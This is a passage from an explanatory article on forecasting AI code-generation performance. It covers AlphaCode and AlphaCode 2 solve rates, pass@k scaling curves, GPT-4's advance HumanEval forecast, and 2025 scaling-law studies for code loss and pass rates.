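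A change to how the model stores its intermediate results let it write almost 13 times as many programs per second, with about the same solve rate for a given number of samples. In the table above, a tenfold increase in samples raised the solve rate by about four points at that stage, so the faster model could solve noticeably more problems on the same hardware in the same time.

### Easy and hard problems

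Most of AlphaCode's successes were on easy problems. These are its solve rates by Codeforces difficulty, with 100,000 samples:

| Difficulty | Test problems | 9 billion parameters | 41 billion | Validation problems | 9 billion | 41 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 37 | 64.7% | 69.5% | 29 | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| 1200–1500 | 21 | 34.1% | 35.4% | 18 | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| 1600–1900 | 25 | 17.7% | 20.6% | 20 | 10.8% | 15.9% |
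| 2000–2300 | 31 | 15.7% | 13.8% | 19 | 26.6% | 19.7% |
| 2400–2700 | 26 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 15 | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| 2800–3100 | 13 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 8 | 12.5% | 14.9% |
| 3200–3500 | 12 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8 | 21.9% | 31.6% |

The easiest group makes up 22% of the test set but more than half of the problems the largest model solved. Adding or removing a few easy problems would change the overall solve rate by more than the difference between the two models.

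The high scores in the bottom row of the validation set are hard to believe, since almost all human contestants fail at this level. Li and colleagues attribute them to the small number of problems and to tests that accept programs too slow for a real contest. On Codeforces, which has stricter tests, the hardest problem AlphaCode solved had a difficulty of 1800.

### Loss rose while the solve rate improved

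During fine-tuning of an early 1-billion-parameter model, the solve rate with ten submissions from 1,024 samples kept improving well after the validation loss began to rise, at about 50,000 steps. The training loss was still falling. Developers normally read this pattern as overfitting, meaning that the model is memorising its training material and getting worse on anything new, and many would stop training at that point.

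Li and colleagues suggest that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones. The loss counts every human solution in the validation set, including the unusual ones, whereas a problem counts as solved if just one program is correct.

A hypothetical example shows how loss can get worse while the solve rate improves. Suppose 90% of human solutions to a problem use method A and 10% use method B. At first, the model writes the A program with probability 1% and the B program with probability 0.1%. Its average loss over whole solutions is −(0.9 × ln 0.01 + 0.1 × ln 0.001), or 4.84. After more training, the probabilities are 2% and 0.0001%. The loss rises slightly to 4.90 because the model now almost never writes the B program. But the chance that a sample is correct rises from 1.1% to 2%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 samples rises from 67% to 87%.

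The opposite can happen too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained small models on a reasoning task about graphs and found that success over many attempts could get worse while the loss kept improving. They explain the mismatch with a quantity called coverage. An answer is badly covered at N attempts if the model gives it at most 1/N of the probability it has in the data, so that N attempts will probably miss it. The share of badly covered answers is at most

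D / (ln N − 1)

where D is the model's excess loss, above the lowest possible, added up over a whole answer. This does connect loss to success, but often too loosely to be useful. For a program of 200 tokens with an excess loss of 0.05 per token, D is 10. With 10,000 attempts, the formula limits the badly covered share to 122%, which is no limit at all.

Forecasting contest results from loss is therefore risky, even when the loss forecast is accurate. A developer who kept the version of AlphaCode with the lowest validation loss would have missed versions that solved more problems. This evidence comes from one early run and concerns fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on many solutions to the same problems. It doesn't show that pretraining loss is useless for comparing models of different sizes.

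### A smaller model beats Codex

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter model on the APPS training problems and compared it with Codex, which had twelve times as many parameters but was not fine-tuned on them. Each system had five submissions per problem. In rows with more than five samples, the system chose its submissions from the samples that passed the example tests.

| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
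|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion, 5 samples | 9.65% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion, 5 samples | 17.67% | 5.24% | 7.06% |
| Codex, 12 billion, 1,000 samples | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion, 1,000 samples | 14.36% | 5.63% | 4.58% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion, 50,000 samples | 20.36% | 9.66% | 7.75% |

AlphaCode, the smaller model, scored higher than Codex on interview and competition problems at both matched sample counts. With 1,000 samples each, Codex kept a clear lead on introductory problems, which are closest to the short functions it wrote well. The exact figures call for some caution because many APPS problems have weak tests. AlphaCode also scored lower on introductory and competition problems with five programs chosen from 1,000 than with five unfiltered ones, when filtering should have raised its score.

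AlphaCode's advantage didn't come from a generally stronger model. Li and colleagues trained a plain 1.1-billion-parameter model on Python from GitHub, and it scored 17.1% on HumanEval, about what the Codex curve gives for that size. Their two-part contest models scored significantly lower. A curve of HumanEval scores against parameters would have placed the 12-billion-parameter Codex far ahead of AlphaCode, but AlphaCode did better on the harder APPS problems.

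### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that kept most of the original procedure but replaced the underlying model with Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model. The team fine-tuned several versions to get more varied samples, first on an enlarged CodeContests and then more briefly on higher-quality data. The system again generates up to a million programs per problem, now all in C++. It discards programs that fail the example tests, groups the rest, and keeps the ten largest groups. A second fine-tuned Gemini Pro estimates how likely each remaining program is to be correct, and the system submits the highest-scoring one from each group.

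AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that this result would beat 85% of entrants on average.

The original scaling curves could not have predicted this jump. Between the two largest AlphaCode models, the solve rate rose 3 points for a tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, another 18 points would have required a million times the compute, far more than any laboratory had in 2023. The report doesn't give Gemini Pro's size or training compute, and the base model, fine-tuning data and selection method all changed at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. The enlarged CodeContests had about 15,000 problems, only an eighth more than before, but the number of human-written programs had more than doubled to 30 million.

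AlphaCode 2 started from a much higher solve rate than AlphaCode but gained about as much from each tenfold increase in samples. It needed about 100 samples to match the original's result with a million. Its solve rate again rose roughly log-linearly, from 25% at 100 samples to 43% at a million, an average of 4.5 percentage points per tenfold increase. The original 41-billion-parameter model averaged 5.0 points between 1,000 and a million samples on its own validation set.

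### Why repeated attempts give regular curves

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same regularity in models not built for contests. Each model wrote 10,000 Python programs for each of 140 CodeContests problems, and the researchers measured pass@k. Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1%, or about ten problems, with 10,000. The eight models in the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If so, the largest Pythia model could not make up for that with 10,000 attempts per problem, even though it was six times the size of Gemma-2B.

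For the models that did solve problems, they fitted the curve

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

with a and b both negative, so that the value approaches 100% as k grows. The fit was good for most models and tasks, though looser than the scaling laws for loss. The choice of formula matters as soon as anyone extrapolates. Drawn through Gemma-2B's scores at 1 and 10,000 attempts, this curve gives 23% at a million. A log-linear curve through the same two points gives 11%, and a simple power law gives an impossible 134%.

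Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family had S-shaped curves of similar steepness, shifted sideways. If that held exactly, switching to a larger model would have the same effect as multiplying the smaller model's number of attempts by a constant, and a few measurements that take little compute would be enough to predict the whole curve. AlphaCode doesn't fit this pattern well. The 1-billion-parameter model needs about 8 times as many samples to match the 41-billion-parameter model at 1,000 samples, and nearly 80 times as many to match it at 10,000. AlphaCode's limit of ten submissions may explain some of the difference, since Brown and colleagues had no such limit, but Li and colleagues found steeper slopes for larger models under pass@k too.

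The curves are surprisingly gradual. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for individual problems and showed that the overall curve is gradual because it averages over problems of very different difficulty.

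If a set has equal numbers of problems that a model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of attempts, the model solves on average 2% of the set with one attempt per problem, 15% with 10, 35% with 100, 55% with 1,000, 75% with 10,000 and 93% with 100,000. Each tenfold increase lets the model solve many more problems in the next-hardest group, so the middle of the curve rises by a steady 20 points, even though each group goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved over about two tenfold increases. If the harder groups contained fewer problems, the curve would flatten earlier.

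The general result concerns the hardest problems. Suppose that, near p = 0, the density of problems with success rate p is C × p^(b−1), where b is now a positive number. For large k,

−ln(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small b means many problems with tiny success rates, and therefore slow progress. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law of this kind can arise only from such a distribution. They tested the idea on 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to get chatbots to answer harmful requests, but not on contest problems. They suspect that benchmark designers help create the pattern by deliberately choosing problems with a wide range of difficulty. A new contest with a different mix could give a different curve for the same model.

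This account suggests that extrapolation would work better if we first estimated the spread of difficulty and then calculated the curve from it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared extrapolation methods on records of 10,000 attempts per problem, including Brown and colleagues' CodeContests data. They fitted each method to a small part of the records and compared its predictions with the full set. The usual method, a straight line on logarithmic axes, did particularly badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. Their own method fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to the success rates of individual problems. It also allocates more attempts to problems that the model has rarely solved, since those determine the overall success rate at large k. Across the models and datasets they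 tried, its predictions came closest to the true values.

Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of solving a given problem. Their method therefore doesn't cover systems that run their programs, read the error messages and try again. It also needs a sample of the model's attempts, so it can estimate an existing model's solve rate over a million attempts but can't forecast a larger model's solve rate on the first attempt.

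## GPT-4, 2023: an accurate advance prediction on HumanEval and a Codeforces rating of 392

OpenAI released GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, in 2023. While the model was still training, the company registered forecasts of how well it would predict a body of code and how often it would solve groups of HumanEval problems. Most of these forecasts were very accurate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report also gives GPT-4's results on contest problems, which were poor, but includes no forecast of them.

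OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders can't check when it made them. If its account is right, the forecasts are stronger evidence than the curves for Codex and AlphaCode, which researchers fitted to results they already had.

### The loss forecast

A laboratory can't train a model of this size over and over to find the best settings. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that gave predictable results across a wide range of scales, and tested them by forecasting GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models trained in the same way. The researchers used the curve

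L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is training compute, and the researchers estimated the constants a, b and c from the small runs, each of which used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The researchers made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. The report doesn't give GPT-4's size, training data or compute, and its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

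The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a later model, quotes OpenAI staff explaining that if test text leaks into the training data, any change that helps a model memorise will look like a gain in ability. They still considered their private code the best test of this kind. They also mentioned a convention that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, so a 10,000-fold gap is about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

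Forecasts like this depend heavily on how well the small models are trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not fit a reliable curve after trying 16 combinations of training settings at each scale, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

### The HumanEval forecast

Loss doesn't tell a developer how many problems a model will solve, so OpenAI also forecast pass rates on HumanEval. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at it that are correct. The formula was

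−E[ln(pass rate)] = α × C^−k

E means the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. −ln(pass rate) is 0 for a problem the model always solves, 2.3 for one it solves on 10% of attempts, and 4.6 for one it solves on 1%. Under the formula, its average falls as a power law in compute. Hu and colleagues later derived the same curve for a single problem from the power law for loss, with parameters in place of compute. Brown and colleagues borrowed it for their pass@k curves, replacing compute with the number of attempts.

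The researchers left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. If the buckets were equal in size, each had about 25 problems. The researchers then extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

The researchers used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that one model never solved would make the average infinite. This rule can distort pass rates that are barely measurable. Suppose a model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.01% and the researchers generate 1,000 programs. About 90% of the time, no program is correct and they have to drop the problem. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one is correct, so they record a pass rate of 0.1%, which is ten times too high. Generating more programs reduces this error,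 and leaving out the hardest problems avoids the largest errors.

The published graph shows the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4's result is very close to the curve. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't give the size of any of the errors.

OpenAI doesn't explain the miss on the easiest problems either. One possible reason is that the pass-rate formula has no equivalent of the constant c in the loss curve, so predicted pass rates approach 100%, while a few ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests would keep actual rates lower. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included such a constant in its forecasts of a 70-billion-parameter model's scores, and removing it increased the errors on all three benchmarks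 checked. The miss may also have been small, because logarithms magnify differences near 100%. If the forecast is 99% and the result is 97%, −ln(pass rate) is three times as large as predicted.

GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval overall, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no forecast of the overall score. The 15 omitted problems are worth 9 points, so even perfect forecasts for the six buckets would have left that score uncertain. A thousandfold gap in compute is also unusually large for such a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues later tested a similar formula and got reliable results only across gaps of about a hundredfold or less.

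### Why average the logarithms?

The average logarithm of the pass rates can follow a straight line even when the solve rate follows an uneven curve. The made-up benchmark below has one easy problem and one hard one, and for each, −ln(pass rate) halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute | Easy problem | Hard problem | Solve rate | Average of −ln(pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
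| 1 | 67.0% | 0.00001% | 33.5% | 8.20 |
| 10 | 81.9% | 0.03% | 41.0% | 4.10 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 13.5% | 54.3% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 36.8% | 67.2% | 0.51 |

The solve rate rises by about 7 points, then 5, then 8, then 13. Someone who saw only the first three models might think it was levelling off near 50%, because the easy problem is almost solved and the hard one still adds little to the rate. The average of the logarithms halves at every step and forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A researcher could extend that line from the first two models to the last.

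The line is straight only because both problems improve at the same rate. If −ln(pass rate) fell more slowly for the hard problem, the average would combine two power laws with different exponents, and the line would bend. Hu and colleagues found that real problems improve at different rates.

The average logarithm also differs from the solve rate. In the last row, an average of 0.51 converts to a pass rate of exp(−0.51), or 60%, but the model solves 67%. In the first row, the converted rate is 0.03% and the solve rate is 33.5%. They differ because converting the average back gives the geometric mean of the pass rates, while the solve rate is their ordinary mean. Xu and colleagues showed that the two means are close when the problems are about equally difficult. For example, pass rates of 20% and 30% have a geometric mean of 24.5% and an ordinary mean of 25%. This is a good reason to sort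 problems into buckets by difficulty, because a forecast of the average logarithm within a bucket is then nearly a forecast of the solve rate.

### Contest results

OpenAI also tested both models on Codeforces and on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
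| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 solved 76% of the easy LeetCode problems but only 7% of the hard ones. GPT-3.5 solved none of the hard problems, which may be a floor effect, like the zeros on APPS in 2021.

For the Codeforces ratings, each model attempted ten recent contests, whose problems it was less likely to have seen in training. Each contest had about six problems, and the model had ten attempts at each. After each contest, the researchers repeatedly adjusted the model's rating, as if it kept performing the same way, until the rating stopped changing. They simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the resulting ratings.

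In roughly half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and received a rating of zero. If that share holds for GPT-4, its rating of 392 combines zeros in half of the simulations with an average of about 780 in the rest. In their best single contests, GPT-4 reached about 1300 and GPT-3.5 about 1000. Both models' overall ratings were below the fifth percentile.

AlphaCode had an estimated rating of 1238 a year earlier, but it had been fine-tuned on contest problems and could choose from far more samples. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these tests. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score would have been a poor guide to how it compared with AlphaCode in a contest.

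### Forecasts need small models that sometimes succeed

OpenAI published no advance forecast for Codeforces or LeetCode, and its HumanEval method would have been hard to apply to difficult contest problems. Suppose again that −ln(pass rate) halves with every tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4 solves a problem on 67% of attempts, a model with 1/1,000 of the compute solves it on about 4%, which can be measured with a few hundred attempts. If GPT-4 solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the smaller model succeeds about once in 26 billion attempts. That rate is too low to measure in practice, so OpenAI would have to leave the problem out under its own rule.

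The exponent in this example is invented, but small models of the time could fail this badly, as AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model did before fine-tuning. HumanEval was much better suited to forecasting because small models could already solve many of its problems occasionally.

Extrapolating from smaller models can also predict a decline when performance improves. OpenAI gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which performance had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

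### Looking below the floor

Giving models a very large number of attempts can reveal progress that an ordinary test misses. It did so for Hu and colleagues on HumanEval, but not for the Pythia models on contest problems. Even when these tiny success rates can be measured, they may not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight tasks that required learning unusual patterns from a few examples. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn several ways of doing a task, and that the fastest-improving one eventually becomes the main one.

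They also proved that the opposite can happen on tasks with several necessary steps. Even if the success rate on each step follows the formula, overall progress slows down because it comes to depend mainly on the step that improves most slowly. A contest problem can have both features, since several algorithms may solve it and each may take several steps to work out and program.

Another approach is to make small models better at the task before measuring them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observed that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models begin to succeed at it. The more fine-tuning examples there are, the weaker a model can be and still begin to succeed. They measured the point where success begins for different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated the trend to no fine-tuning.

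They described a model's score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss after pretraining, B is the score it gets by guessing, and A is how steeply the score rises after take-off. E is the loss at which take-off happens. If L is above E, the model only guesses. For D fine-tuning examples, they fitted

E(D) = g + h × (ln D)^m

where g, h and m are constants. To forecast take-off without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of worked examples that the model sees in its prompt.

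Snell and colleagues tested this on general knowledge, school arithmetic, common sense and grammar. They fitted the curves to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true take-off loss. Using only earlier versions of the small model, they could still forecast a take-off that needed about four times as much compute on two tests and about twice as much on the other two. They acknowledge that this is far short of OpenAI's thousandfold, but OpenAI was forecasting performance on problems that its small models could already solve.

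The method's forecasts can also depend heavily on which training examples are sampled. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of training examples at each data size. On the common-sense test, the forecast was off by 0.04 with one set of samples and by 1.56 with the other.

Snell and colleagues then tried the method on APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems on which the models of 2021 had done badly. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved about two, two and eight of the 5,000 test problems (0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16%). These scores show almost no trend to extrapolate. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on different shares of the APPS training problems, from 1/256 to all of them, the take-off in scores again shifted towards weaker models.

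From this they forecast that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS problems without fine-tuning at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion. They could not check the forecast because Meta's largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion parameters. Training a 325-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data would take about 4.6 times as much compute as that model, which is slightly further ahead than any of their successful tests had predicted.

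This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal progress that ordinary scores don't show, even on programming problems. But the forecast covers only the point where scores start to rise, so a developer can't use it to predict how many problems a larger model would solve. It also applies only to models trained on the same data as LLaMA 2, which Meta reportedly had not optimised for code. At just 7 billion parameters, a model from Qwen2.5-Coder, a later family built for programming, was well past the point where APPS scores start to rise.

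## Scaling laws for code and for pass rates, 2025

In 2025 several research groups trained large sets of small models and fitted curves to the results. Some curves predict a model's loss on code from its parameter count and number of training tokens, while others predict pass rates directly. None of these studies tested models on contest problems, but they can show how far ahead such forecasts work and where forecasting contest performance would be difficult.

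### Loss on code

Two of the papers, both from 2025, share the main title *Scaling Laws for Code*. The October paper, by Luo, Zheng and colleagues, is subtitled *A More Data-Hungry Regime* and treats code as a whole. The December paper, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, is subtitled *Every Programming Language Matters* and fits a separate curve for each of seven languages.

Luo and colleagues trained 117 models on public GitHub code. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and saw 2 to 128 billion tokens. The test text was 6.3 million tokens of a company's private production code. With N for parameters and D for tokens, the Chinchilla law came out as

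L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

Putting two model sizes and two token budgets into this formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| 3 billion | 0.312 | 0.273 |

Suppose a developer starts with the small model and 10 billion training tokens. Ten times the parameters would cut the loss by 0.028, and ten times the tokens would cut it by 0.039. Either change takes ten times the compute, so more data is the better choice. At 100 billion tokens, however, another tenfold increase in data would cut the loss by only 0.020, while ten times the parameters would still cut it by 0.028. Whether data or size helps more therefore depends on the number of training tokens per parameter.

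Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, the Farseer law:

L = exp(−0.0047 × N^0.239 − 0.8188) + exp(62.8936 × N^−0.0614 − 14.0414) × D^(−exp(−0.0209 × N^0.1943 − 0.1826))

In the Farseer law, the exponent on training data (D) depends on model size (N), so the value of extra data can change with model size. The Farseer and Chinchilla laws fit the 117 models about equally well, with average errors of 0.82% and 1.03%, but their predictions differ widely at much larger scales. The minimum loss is 0.2193 under the Chinchilla fit and almost zero under the Farseer fit.

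To test the forecasts, the researchers trained three more models with about twice the compute of the largest run in the fit. They used the same compute budget for all three but split it differently for each.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Actual loss | Chinchilla forecast | Farseer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
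| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

Farseer's forecasts were off by about 1% or less, and Chinchilla's by 1.7% to 3.5%. Chinchilla's percentage errors look small because most of each forecast is a constant, 0.2193. If we count only the loss above that constant, its first two forecasts were about a quarter too high. Both laws also predicted that the run with 424 tokens per parameter would have a lower loss than the run with 20, but its loss was slightly higher.

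### More parameters or more data?

For ordinary text, the usual rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter. The Farseer fit put the best ratio for code at 150 for this budget, and the model with that ratio did have the lowest loss of the three. In this sense code is data-hungry. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill data-hungry at a given compute budget if the best model for it is smaller, and trained on more tokens, than the best model for overall prediction. Luo and colleagues suggest that code is data-hungry because it is repetitive, so a model must be trained on a lot of it to encounter something new.

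Three runs aren't enough to locate the best ratio exactly, and the measured difference between 20 and 150 tokens per parameter was only 0.003. But under the Chinchilla fit, a run with the best ratio would match the loss of the run with 20 tokens per parameter using about 37% less compute.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters also rises with the computing budget. The same fit gives a ratio of about 68 for 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, 118 for ten times as many and 205 for a hundred times as many. If the trend continued to 6 × 10²³ operations, the best model would have 13 billion parameters and train on 7.8 trillion tokens of code. That is almost nine times the 896 billion tokens in Luo and colleagues' whole training collection, and contest problems are far scarcer than ordinary code. The researchers think the shortage of code helps explain why specialised code models tend to be small.

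Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about data by a different route. They trained 420 models, covering every combination of ten sizes (0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters), six token budgets (2 to 64 billion) and seven languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. For each language they fitted

L = (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β + L∞

This is the Chinchilla law written slightly differently, with L∞ as the floor. The paper reports that adding data lowered the loss more than adding parameters did in every language. Python had the largest exponents and so gained most from scale, while Rust had notably smaller ones. C# had the lowest floor and Python the highest, which means that Python's next token is harder to predict, not that contest problems are harder to solve in Python. The seven languages don't include C++, which AlphaCode 2 used for all its programs.

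Both papers find that code models need a lot of data, but their formulas imply opposite changes in the ratio of data to parameters as models get much larger. Yang and colleagues fitted a combined law for their recommended mix of languages, with exponents of 0.2186 for parameters and 0.6859 for data, and a floor of 0.2025. The data term therefore shrinks much faster than the size term, so a developer with a growing budget should soon put most of the increase into parameters. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of about 3.3 under this law but rises by a factor of about 1.7 under the Chinchilla fit by Luo and colleagues.

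The two sets of exponents may differ because they come from different measurements. The combined law describes a weighted mix of losses on writing code and on translating it between programming languages, and much of the training data consisted of the same programs in several languages. A developer cannot safely assume that either set will hold for a new dataset.

Adding a second programming language to the training data can lower loss more than repeating the first. Yang and colleagues compared two passes over 64 billion tokens of one language with one pass plus 64 billion tokens of another. For Java, replacing the second pass with C# cut the loss from 0.903 to 0.718. Most languages benefited from being paired with another, but Python did slightly worse with five of the six others.

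Luo and colleagues did 234 further training runs in which ordinary text made up 30% or 70% of the data. The text helped small models that had little code to train on, but hurt larger ones. For models with 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gave the lowest loss at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. The clearest benefit they describe is for a model with 32 million parameters, but this is extrapolated from the fitted curve, since the smallest model they trained had 200 million.

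This result may not carry over to contests. The test text was production code, but a contestant also has to understand a problem statement, which is mostly ordinary language. AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model did almost as well when pretrained on mostly ordinary text as when pretrained on GitHub code, at least with 100,000 samples.

### From loss to working programs

A loss forecast can be accurate to within a few percent and still be a poor guide to whether a model will write a particular program. For the model with 150 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla forecast was too high by 0.0085 per token. Over a 200-token program, the error adds up to 1.7, which makes the forecast probability of that program too low by a factor of e^1.7, or about 5.5. With the Farseer forecast for the same model, the probability would be off by only 6%. These figures assume that the program is as predictable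 as the test code and that only one version of it counts, but a real problem has many correct solutions. When AlphaCode was fine-tuned, its loss and solve rate moved in opposite directions.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues did measure how often the models' programs worked, using MultiPL-E, a benchmark that translates short exercises such as HumanEval's into other programming languages. Each model made one pass over the same trillion tokens, 900 billion of them code, so only model size varied. The average pass@1 over five languages was 9.8% for 0.5 billion parameters, 17.0% for 1.5 billion, 21.6% for 3 billion and 32.5% for 7 billion. If scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter results would predict 27% for the largest model, more than 5 points below its actual score.

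The order of the training data mattered too. When the researchers placed each program next to its translation into another language, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose slightly, to 33.8%, but its Python score fell from 34.2% to 26.2%. A forecast of the average would have been nearly right for both versions, but the drop would have mattered to a developer who wanted a model to compete in Python.

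### Forecasting pass rates directly

Forecasting loss first and then converting it into a score gives errors two chances to enter. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that these errors compound, and that predicting the score directly from training compute works better. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α

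Q is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula resembles OpenAI's for GPT-4, but it takes the logarithm of the overall score instead of averaging the logarithms for individual problems. This works even if a model never solves some problems, though the researchers acknowledge that the trend then depends heavily on what is in the benchmark.

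The study covers 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Code made up 15% of the main training mixture. The researchers backtested the formula by fitting it to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicting the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Two of the twelve benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), tested programming.

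| Benchmark | Average error, power law | Average error, curve with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |
| LBPP | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

These forecasts are good, and they are among the clearest evidence that scores on short programming exercises can be predicted. The 1.5-point error on LBPP is larger than it seems, because the models' scores were low and the average relative error was 13%. The better formula also differed between the two benchmarks, and a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The forecasts also spanned only a 6.7-fold gap, compared with a thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast.

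Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit because such low scores were too noisy. If every small model scored below 5% on a set of contest problems, this rule, like OpenAI's, would leave little or nothing to fit.

The researchers also extended the formula to k attempts:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

In this version α is negative, because failures become rarer as compute grows. The last term lets extra attempts help stronger models more, as the researchers saw on HumanEval. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs with up to 32 attempts and predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 points.

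### How far ahead can a pass-rate forecast reach?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested pass@k forecasts over a much longer range in their study of pretraining laws. They used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because the developers had released many partly trained versions with known token counts. The test set contained 128 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 128 competition mathematics problems. To measure very low pass rates, the researchers aimed to draw between 32,000 and a million answers per problem from each model. The results below are for GSM8K.

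They compared three formulas for −ln(pass@k):

| What the forecaster knows | Formula |
|---|---|
| Training compute C | E + A/C^α |
| Parameters N and tokens D | E + A/N^β + B/D^γ |
| Average probability G of a reference solution | E + K × (−ln G)^κ |

The constants differ between formulas and change with k. A reference solution is a worked answer supplied with the problem, and G is the average probability that the model writes it out exactly.

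The backtest's target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers first fit the formulas to only the models that used the least compute, then gradually added larger ones, checking the prediction each time. With one or 100 attempts, the compute formula became reliable once the fit included models with about 1/100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it needed models with about 1/30. The formula with parameters and tokens needed models with about 1/300 to 1/100.

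Even then, the typical error for one attempt was about 10% of −ln(pass@1). If the true pass rate is 5%, that error gives a forecast of either 3.7% or 6.7%. That could be good enough for planning a training run, but on a long contest set the forecast could be off by many problems.

The constants in the third formula were far more stable. They settled near their final values even when the researchers used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. This stability doesn't by itself allow forecasts much further ahead, because the formula needs the target model's own value of G, which a laboratory must forecast if it hasn't trained the model yet. The formula's predictions were also no more accurate overall than those of the other formulas, since they were slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many.

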